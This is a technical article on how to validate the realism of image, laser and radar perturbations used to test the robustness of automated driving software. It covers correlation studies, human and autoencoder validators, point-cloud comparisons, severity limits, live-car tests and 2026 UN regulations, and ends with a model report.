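| Night and rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The simulated rainy night scored 0.59, close to the 0.61 for the real one, but only because the simulated night was too difficult even without rain. Adding rain at night lowered the real score by 0.15 and raised the simulated one by 0.03. Testers should therefore compare the change caused by a perturbation with the change caused by the real condition, as well as the scores themselves. The real data are limited to 60 labelled frames from one video per condition, so other rainy nights could give different results.

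In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied many segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or car. All were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken mostly in good weather. The researchers tested the models on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at the middle of five strengths, and on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. They then calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the two sets.

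The study lists 26 model designs for Cityscapes. Treating them as independent gives the approximate intervals in the last column.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

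The weak result for brightness is unsurprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Many of the 26 designs share components, so the true intervals are probably wider.

A high correlation means models with high scores on synthetic snow also tend to have high scores on real snow. This helps a team choose between models, but it does not show that the synthetic snow is realistic. For example, three models could score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 on synthetic snow and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 on real snow. The correlation would be exactly 1, although the synthetic snow is far too mild. Each score is also an average over many images, so a high correlation is possible even if some of the synthetic images could never occur in reality.

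The study's results show the same thing. Synthetic snow had the highest correlation of any single corruption, even though it looks different from real snow to a human observer. Synthetic frost, which places a picture of ice over the image, predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

One possible reason is that better models score higher on almost any image. A tester can check this by correlating scores on clean images with scores in real snow. If that correlation is also close to 0.87, the synthetic snow adds little information.

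Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, as does *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark. The evidence supports this for ranking models by their average score over many corruptions. But a team that tests a single fog perturbation should judge it by the figure for fog alone, which is weak.

ACDC also allows a more direct test because it pairs its photographs of bad weather with photographs of the same places in normal conditions. A tester can add artificial fog to the normal photographs and compare a model's errors on them with its errors in real fog at the same places. This removes much of the difference between scenes, though not the difference in traffic. Retraining a model on the artificial fog and testing it in real fog would give further evidence.

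### Human assessors

People can judge an input without running the driving software. Riccio and Tonella's study, in which 220 assessors often accepted images whose digit had changed, also shows how to organise such a review. The researchers recruited assessors on a crowdsourcing platform, admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%, and put one very easy image in each survey to catch people who were not paying attention. Two assessors classified each image, with the option of answering that it did not belong to the task. The researchers discarded an image if its two assessors disagreed about its validity.

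Discarding images that assessors disagree about can make a perturbation method look better than it is. Of 100 house-number images from the generator DeepXplore, two assessors both accepted 52, both rejected 16 and disagreed about 32. The reported validity rate of 77% is 52 out of the 68 they agreed on. A tester should report the disagreements separately, because they show where the perturbation makes images ambiguous.

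For driving images, assessors need one question about realism and another about which objects the software should detect.

The review should also include real images from the condition in question as a baseline, without telling the assessors which are real. For example, if they call 10% of real fog photographs unrealistic, a figure of 12% for artificial fog images does not seem to be a problem (both figures are invented).

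A stricter method is to show assessors a real and an artificial fog image side by side and ask which is artificial. Assessors who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time. With 100 correct answers in 200 independent pairs, the 90% interval is about 44% to 56%. This result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points around 50%.

People are less useful for judging laser scans and object histories. Most have never seen a point cloud, and nobody can see from a plotted path whether a tracker's errors are correlated over time. Even for images, looking realistic is not enough. The simulated rain at the Dutch junction looked realistic to its creators, but it did not affect the detector as real rain did.

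### Automated validators

Reviewing thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs to check them. Riccio and Tonella compared their assessors' answers with those of two such programs, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on real images reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the programs reject an image if its reconstruction is too poor.

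The programs agreed with people on 78% of images on average, but agreement ranged from 11% to 100% depending on the program, the generator and the type of image. The 11% came from DAIV on handwritten digits that DeepXplore had altered. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 images that people accepted, and accepted all 18 that people rejected. DeepXplore often lightened the digits' black backgrounds, which affects an autoencoder much more than a human reader.

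On ordinary photographs, both validators agreed with people 87% of the time, but only because they accepted every image, including six that people had rejected. Testers should therefore check how many invalid images a validator catches, as well as its overall agreement with people.

Like the error comparison, autoencoders detect unfamiliar images, not unrealistic ones, so they can also reject real but unusual images.

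Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combine 13 measures of the difference between an original image and its altered version. These include changes in texture, in the distribution of pixel values and in the objects that a segmentation network finds. The procedure works as follows:

1. People label a sample of image pairs as valid or invalid.
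2. A classifier learns from these labels which combinations of the 13 measures indicate an invalid image.
3. The classifier labels the remaining pairs, but only its confident answers count.
4. People label some of the uncertain pairs, the classifier learns from the new labels, and the last two steps repeat until every pair has a label.

The method was tested on photographs of power-line equipment to which an image generator had added rain, fog or snow. Human reviewers had judged about 46% of the 6,493 altered images invalid. The method labelled 96% of the images correctly when people labelled 19.5% of them, and 99% when people labelled 43%. On a public set of small photographs, reaching 96% required human labels for 48.8% of the images.

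These accuracy figures include the images that people labelled, which count as correct by definition. At 96% accuracy with 19.5% human labels, the classifier was wrong on about 5% of the images it labelled itself. The equivalent error rate on the public set is about 8%. The error rate on images that no person checked is a better basis for comparing validators than overall accuracy.

A driving team would need to collect its own labels and should define an invalid image differently. Ghobari and colleagues count an image as invalid if, for example, the snow is so dense that even experts could not inspect the equipment. An equally dense snowstorm could be realistic and important in a driving test. If the original image shows where a pedestrian is standing, the correct answer is still known even when a reviewer can't see the pedestrian in the altered image. The software may be unable to detect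 the pedestrian either, but the vehicle should still slow down.

### Comparing the sensor data directly

Engineers who simulate laser scanners and radar have to decide whether the simulated measurements resemble real ones. *Towards a Generally Accepted Validation Methodology for Sensor Models* (Rosenberger, Wendler and colleagues, 2019) reports that experts mostly did this by looking at plots. The paper shows real and simulated laser scans of two partly hidden cars. One pair looks different and the other more similar, but without a suitable measure nobody can tell whether either simulation is good enough.

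Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021), in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, compare both the raw radar data and the output of the software that uses them. They drive cars fitted with precise positioning equipment around a test site, recreate the same drive in simulation and run the same tracker on the real and the simulated data. They then compare the two at four levels:

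| | Overall comparison | Comparison of single features |
|---|---|---|
| **Radar points** | Distance between the two point clouds | Number of points, and the distributions of their distance, direction and speed |
| **Tracked objects** | Combined tracking error and overlap of the boxes | Position errors and number of objects |

One of their measures for point clouds is the average distance from each real point to the nearest simulated one. For M real points x and N simulated points y:

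$$D(X,Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ \min_{1\le n\le N}\lVert x_m - y_n\rVert$$

The distance between two point clouds depends on which cloud it is measured from. Suppose the real cloud has two points, and the simulation reproduces both exactly but adds a false point 10 m from the nearest real one. The average distance to the nearest point in the other cloud is zero when measured from the real points, but (0 + 0 + 10) / 3 ≈ 3.3 m when measured from the simulated points. Ngo and colleagues use the larger value, so the measure detects both missing and extra points.

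Rosenberger and colleagues divide the space into cells and calculate what share of the cells occupied in the real scan are also occupied in the simulated one. Simulated points in cells that are empty in the real scan do not lower this score. The score also depends on cell size, since large cells hide small shifts.

Comparing only the tracked objects could have led to the wrong conclusion about which radar simulation was most realistic. Ngo and colleagues tested an ideal model without measurement errors, a model fitted to real measurements, and a model that traces the paths of radar waves. When a car drove in a figure of eight in front of the radar, the ideal model gave the tracks most similar to those from real data, even though it leaves out the sensor's errors. It spreads its points evenly around the car's outline, which makes the car easy to track. The tracker was also accurate on the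 real data because engineers had tuned it for that data, so both tracks stayed close to the car's true path.

The researchers combine the four levels by scaling each result from 0 to 1 and averaging them. A single number makes simulations easy to compare, but it can hide a serious fault at one level. For example, results of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8 have the same average as four results of 0.2. A tester should report the levels separately and set a limit for each.

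The same comparison can test a perturbation. The artificial fog described earlier only deletes laser points, but real fog also reflects some laser light, creating false points close to the scanner. Comparing the number of points at each distance in artificial and real fog scans would show this difference, even if the detector ignored the false points.

In a later dissertation, *A Methodology for Validation of a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing*, Ngo (2023) trained a neural network to distinguish real from simulated radar points and used it to measure realism. The network detected characteristic differences better than conventional measures. Once trained, it can also judge a simulation without a matching real recording. But a network that has learned the flaws of one simulation may not recognise those of another, so a tester should first try it on perturbations with known faults.

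No comparison of this kind proves that a sensor model is valid in general. Rosenberger and colleagues instead aim for "sample validity", which means a systematic series of tests on real samples has failed to show that the model is wrong. They also require different scenes for fitting the model and for testing it. For a perturbation, the tester should therefore state the sensor, distances and weather that the real samples covered, because artificial fog that matches real fog at 50 m visibility may be wrong at 200 m.

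### Which check catches which fault

A perturbation can pass any one check in the table and still have other faults, so a tester should choose checks that detect the faults the perturbation could have.

| Fault | Check that can catch it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A car's altered history requires impossible acceleration or turning | Physical limits on motion | Error comparison, if the predictor resists the change |
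| An image contains meaningless or misplaced objects | Human assessors | Autoencoder-based validators |
| The recorded answer is no longer correct | People who label the altered input without seeing the original answer | Any check of realism alone |
| Noise has the right size but changes too quickly | Comparison with real errors over consecutive frames | Inspection of single images or scans |
| A scan has missing or extra points | Comparison of point clouds in both directions | Comparison of tracked objects |
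| Artificial weather is too weak or too strong | Change in error compared with real weather at the same places | Correlation across models |
| The altered feature is one that the model ignores | Comparison of the sensor data, or human assessors for images | Any comparison of that model's errors |
| The two data sets follow different labelling rules | Inspection of false and missed detections | Significance tests on detection scores |
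| Steering errors match but the car drives differently | Tests in which the software controls the car | Tests on recorded images |

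## Using the result in a robustness evaluation

Before a robustness test, the tester uses evidence about validity to accept, reject or weaken a perturbation. During the test, this evidence limits how severe the perturbation may be. Afterwards, it helps the tester decide whether a failure is credible enough to count against the software.

### Selecting the perturbations

Testers mostly select perturbations by looking at images. PerturbationDrive, an open-source library for testing camera-based driver assistance, offers 38 static perturbations, which alter each image separately. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) inspected each one and chose a standard set that preserves the meaning of the scene, leaving out vertical flips and changes that remove the road.

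To set the maximum severity, three assessors independently watched each effect get stronger until they could no longer tell from the image what a driver should do. The maximum is just below that point, and the library divides the range into five equal levels.

This procedure ensures that the correct answer is still known, but not that the input could occur. Zigzag lines pass because a person can still see the road behind them. The levels also have no physical unit, so level 3 fog could be common while level 3 noise never occurs. To use the results as evidence about road safety, a tester has to convert each level to a measurable quantity, such as visibility in metres, and find out how often each value occurs.

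Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used an earlier version of the library in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 types of perturbation from 20 sources and dropped rotation, shear, reflection and two kinds of AI-generated image as invalid. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 ms per image, too slow for a simulator that shows 30 images per second.

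They tested the remaining 32 types on SegFormer, a segmentation model, and on DAVE-2, a network that controlled a car's steering and speed in two simulators. The table gives averages over five severity levels. SegFormer's score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. It was 0.66 on unaltered images. The other columns show how many of 50 drives succeeded.

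| Perturbation | SegFormer score | Udacity simulator | Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |

A team that judged a perturbation's realism by the software's errors would keep artificial snow after testing SegFormer but reject it after testing DAVE-2 in Udacity. If the team inspected the images instead, it would at least use the same list of perturbations for every model.

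The researchers then retrained both networks on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather that neither network had been trained on. SegFormer's score rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain and from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog. DAVE-2's success rate in rain rose from 42% to 78%, but this is only about five more roads out of 14. Even if no road got worse, a sign test would give p = 0.06. The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% in dark, overcast scenes, is doubtful because the study reports only seven failures before retraining. All its other success rates fit 14 roads, so the 5% should probably be 50%.

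Many of the perturbations used in training, such as false colours, do not occur on the road. A tester can therefore exclude a perturbation from the safety evidence and still use it for training, where it only has to improve the software.

Some developers state how little is known about the realism of their perturbations. Kitware, the company behind the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) library, has a public status page called *Validation and Trust* (2026). In February 2026, the page listed the correctness of the code as verified and "operational realism" as still in progress. Kitware recommends the toolkit for early screening and for comparing models, but not for regulatory certification or as the only source of validation.

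### Deciding before the scores are known

A tester who knows the robustness scores can change the outcome just by choosing which perturbations count. In this invented example, two predictors fail in the following shares of cases:

| Perturbation | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 10% | 15% |
| Missing points | 12% | 16% |
| Late detection | 40% | 17% |
| Average of all three | 20.7% | 16.0% |
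| Average without late detection | 11.0% | 15.5% |

Predictor B performs better across the three perturbations combined. If predictor A's developers then argue that the late detections were unrealistic, and the tester agrees to exclude them, predictor A performs better. The argument might be correct, but nobody would have looked for it if predictor A had done well.

The tester should record the perturbations, their severity limits and the reasons for them before running the software under test. If someone later finds a mistake, such as noise applied in the wrong units, the tester should correct it, rerun every model and report both sets of results.

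The validity decision should also use recordings from different drives than the robustness test. If a team adjusts artificial fog until it matches real fog on 50 scenes, part of that match will be specific to those scenes, so the fog will look more realistic there than elsewhere. If the validity check compares forecast errors, it should also use a different predictor from the robustness test, to avoid the circularity described earlier.

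Some perturbations depend on the tested model by design. PerturbationDrive can find the pixels that a network relies on most and alter only those, for example by placing raindrops on them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but each model then receives different images, so the tester has to check their realism for each model separately.

PerturbationDrive can also search automatically for combinations of road, perturbation and severity that make the car fail. The search favours the most harmful inputs its settings allow, so loose severity limits will lead it to inputs that could never occur. The tester has to set these limits before the search starts. The failure rate in these tests is also not an estimate of how often the car would fail on the road.

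### Setting the range of severity

Testing at several perturbation levels shows where the software starts to fail. These levels should stay within the range that the realism evidence covers, and the tester should report results from any level beyond that range separately as a stress test.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the driving model Alpamayo R1 with four strengths of camera noise, given by the standard deviation σ. ADE is measured against the true path and was 2.00 m on clean images. The last column uses the whole-path distance from the unperturbed forecast.

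| σ | Mean ADE | 95% interval | Rise in ADE | Forecasts that moved more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.01 m | 1.93 to 2.10 m | 0.01 m | 18.8% |
| 30 | 2.07 m | 1.98 to 2.15 m | 0.07 m | 48.5% |
| 50 | 2.16 m | 2.07 to 2.24 m | 0.15 m | 61.0% |
| 70 | 2.30 m | 2.21 to 2.40 m | 0.30 m | 70.6% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the four averages and conclude that each extra 10 units of noise adds about 0.05 m of error. But the error rises by 0.06 m, then 0.09 m, then 0.14 m, so the true curve probably bends upwards and the line would underestimate the effect of stronger noise. They acknowledge that four points are limited evidence for a line.

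The severity limit determines which of these figures matters. The researchers link σ = 10 to ordinary camera noise and σ = 70 to the strong amplification a camera uses in low light. A camera does not need that amplification in daylight, so σ = 70 is hard to justify for a sunny scene. If a tester's evidence supports noise only up to σ = 30, the credible rise in ADE is 0.07 m rather than 0.30 m.

A tester also needs a tail result, because mean ADE can barely change even when many individual forecasts move a long way. The mildest noise moved almost one forecast in five by more than 5 m, but its effect on mean ADE was not significant (p = 0.637). That p-value puts the 90% interval for the change in mean ADE somewhere within −0.04 to 0.07 m, so the noise would also pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 m.

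Some of that movement may come from the model's randomness. Alpamayo R1 samples its output randomly, and the researchers reset the random seed before each run so that identical images would give identical forecasts. If the images differ even slightly, the same seed can lead to a different sample. The researchers don't report how far forecasts on clean images move between seeds. In a separate experiment in the same study, noise of σ = 30 gave a mean ADE of 1.97 m, lower than the 2.01 m for clean images, so the effect of moderate noise on the mean is uncertain.

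The average also hides differences between situations. Under the strongest noise, ADE rose by 0.36 m in scenes with a stop signal and by 0.34 m when the car was following another vehicle, but by only 0.14 m when it was passing one.

### A tiny p-value beside its effect size

Alpamayo R1 also writes a short explanation of each decision, for example that it is slowing down because the car ahead is braking. Priyadershi and Frtunikj checked whether forecasts moved further when a perturbation changed the explanation. They counted even a one-word difference as a change.

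| Explanation | Cases | Mean whole-path distance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,525 | 4.13 m | 2.16 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.82 m | 15.39 m |

The difference has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.12. Dividing the whole-path distances by 8, the square root of the 64 points on each path, gives typical distances of about 0.5 m and 2.7 m per point.

The p-value is very small mainly because there are so many cases. With 20 cases in each group, the same effect size would give p ≈ 0.001. The 15,968 cases are also not independent, since they come from only 1,996 clips with eight perturbations each. The effect size is large, and it is more informative than the p-value.

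Even with a large effect size, a change in the explanation isn't a reliable warning of a large shift in the forecast. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the explanation changed would miss 35% of the forecasts that moved more than 5 m and give a false alarm for 10% of the others. It would also need the clean image for comparison, which a car on the road does not have.

This comparison concerns the link between two outputs of the model. It would be equally significant if the noise and fog were unrealistic, so it cannot help a tester decide which perturbations to accept.

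### From recorded data to a moving car

A test on recorded data shows how much a perturbation changes the software's output, but not what happens when each output affects the next image. Lambertenghi and colleagues studied this with their Volkswagen on a 450 m stretch of public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They first applied each perturbation to a 128-second recording, then to the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h. They started at the strongest level and moved to weaker ones only if the car failed.

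The tests covered a network that steers from camera images and a separate system that detects obstacles with laser scanners and plans a path around them. The steering errors in the table are typical differences from the network's output on unperturbed images, measured at the worst severity level and converted to degrees of steering-wheel angle.

| Perturbation | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road at the strongest level |
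|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter (camera) | 18° steering error | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Pixelation (camera) | 36° steering error | Oversteered after 72% of the route |
| Histogram equalisation (camera) | 65° steering error | Completed the route |
| Raindrops (camera) | 79° steering error | Completed the route |
| Impulse noise (laser) | 95% of detections kept | Collision |
| Random loss of points (laser) | 65% of detections kept | Completed the route |

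With impulse noise, the car also failed at both weaker levels, although the detector still found almost all the obstacles in the recording. During the drives, the researchers saw parked cars briefly disappear and reappear in the detector's output, which an average detection rate does not show. They suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a path.

Across all the perturbations, the two kinds of test were moderately correlated. The rank correlation between steering error on recorded data and failure on the road was 0.56 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.64). For the laser system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61).

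The researchers also report that none of the five worst camera perturbations on recorded data was among the five worst on the road. This result is weaker than it sounds because they appear to have driven each combination of perturbation and severity only once. Each combination's failure rate is therefore either 0% or 100%, and dozens tie for worst. Some of the mismatches in the table may also be ordinary variation between drives.

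Live testing can also force the tester to replace a perturbation with a simpler one. The most detailed snow simulation took about 36 seconds per laser scan, but the limit on the car was 0.2 seconds, so Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote faster approximations. Their fast fog was harsher than the detailed versions, and the detector kept 77% of its detections on average, compared with 95% and 88% with two detailed versions. The car collided at all three levels of the fast fog. Evidence that a detailed fog model is realistic would not apply to these collisions because the car never drove with that model, so the tester has to validate the version that runs in the car.

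Finally, they retrained the steering network on all the camera perturbations and drove both versions three times in each of five real conditions.

| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

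The improvement is large, but retraining also doubled the number of training images, and the researchers did not test a network retrained on extra clean images. They used the same street for training and testing. Because they trained on all the perturbations together, the result doesn't show that the artificial rain or glare was realistic, since training on varied images of any kind may have helped.

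### Deciding whether a failure is credible

After the test, the tester labels each failure. A failure is credible if the perturbation is valid at that severity and the change is larger than the software's normal variation between runs. If evidence for either condition is missing, the failure is doubtful. If the evidence shows that the input is impossible or the reference answer is wrong, the failure is invalid and is not evidence about road safety.

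By this standard, the collisions in the fast artificial fog are doubtful evidence of how the car behaves in real fog. They still show that the car fails when the scanner loses distant points, and the team can look for real conditions that cause this loss. The tester should keep a doubtful failure on record and gather more evidence about it.

Reviewers who see only the failures will tend to find excuses for them. They should judge a random mixture of failures and successes without knowing which is which. The mixture also lets the tester calculate the failure rate correctly. In an invented example, a test has 1,000 cases and 60 failures, and the reviewers find 200 cases doubtful, including 40 of the failures. The failure rate among credible cases is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. Removing the doubtful failures but keeping the doubtful successes would give 20 out of 960, or 2.1%, which is too low.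 The tester should report the 2.5% together with the 6.0% for all cases.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448 (SOTIF) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when glare blinds a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite ISO 21448 as a reason to test noise, fog and lighting, since it calls for robustness in the vehicle's intended operating conditions. They do not mention a statistical test that either document requires, and they chose their 5 m limit themselves. A team that claims a p-value satisfies one of these standards should cite the exact clause.

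BSI presents its related standard, *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, as guidance.

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026. Countries approved identical requirements under two international agreements, and officials expect them to take effect in January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Manufacturers must show that their tests meet credibility criteria and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The version under the older agreement is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

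The rules centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

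For simulated data, the draft mainly requires documentation. An amendment proposed shortly before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to state the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London gives a simulation vendor's reading of the draft. He writes that manufacturers must also document error estimates and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results, but that the draft sets no accuracy threshold or method for demonstrating quality.

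According to explanatory text on GlobalAutoRegs, assessors can also ask for further tests with different starting conditions, parameter ranges or environmental assumptions, as long as the toolchain can support them. A manufacturer that has validated its simulated fog at only one density may therefore have trouble meeting a request for tests at another.

Two other regulations, both published on EUR-Lex, take a similar approach. The European Union's regulation on automated driving sets criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains, and the UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex of principles for judging their credibility. Regulators are still discussing credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins for wider use of virtual tests, according to the GlobalAutoRegs summary of a 2026 workshop.

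Under the UN rules, a significance test is one piece of evidence in a larger argument, and the manufacturer has to choose and defend the test. Most of the relevant wording concerns simulators, but perturbed recordings are also partly artificial, so a careful manufacturer would document the perturbation software as it would a simulator.

### A one-page report for one perturbation

The following model report continues the running example of 2,000 vehicles in 100 scenes. All its figures and dates are invented. The perturbation shifts the recorded positions of tracked cars.

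| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Source** | Position errors of the team's own tracker, measured against labels on 40 drives |
| **Severity** | 0.45 m for cars 40 to 60 m away, the 95th percentile of the measured errors, with a correlation of 0.9 between frames; other distances measured separately |
| **Reference data** | Real tracker output from 12 further drives |
| **Independent realism evidence** | On the 12 drives, the real errors had a 95th percentile of 0.47 m and a correlation of 0.88. No altered history exceeds the physical limits on acceleration or turning. |
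| **Validity decision** | Admitted up to 0.45 m on 2 March, before the robustness test on 9 March |
| **Robustness data** | 2,000 vehicles in 100 scenes, from drives not used above |
| **Unit of analysis** | Scene, because changes within a scene have a correlation of 0.3 |
| **Effect** | Mean FDE against the true path rises by 0.02 m (90% interval −0.02 to 0.06 m) |
| **Margin** | 0.10 m, fixed on 2 March from the free space in a lane |
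| **Tail result** | 12 forecasts newly miss by more than 5 m and 4 no longer do, a net rise of 0.4 percentage points (90% interval 0.0 to 0.8; limit 0.5) |
| **Robustness decision** | The mean change is within the margin. The test does not show that the rise in large misses is within its limit. The team will inspect the 12 forecasts and test more scenes. |
| **Not covered** | Missed detections, exchanged identities, heavy rain |

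The validity decision and the robustness decision have separate rows because the robustness decision must not change the validity decision. The 12 new large misses are a reason to examine the predictor, but the perturbation stays on the list whatever the team finds. If the team later obtains heavy-rain recordings with larger tracking errors, it can raise the severity limit, but it should then write a new report and test the software on fresh scenes.

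The report contains no p-value for the hypothesis of zero effect. A reader can calculate one from the interval, but it would not change either decision.
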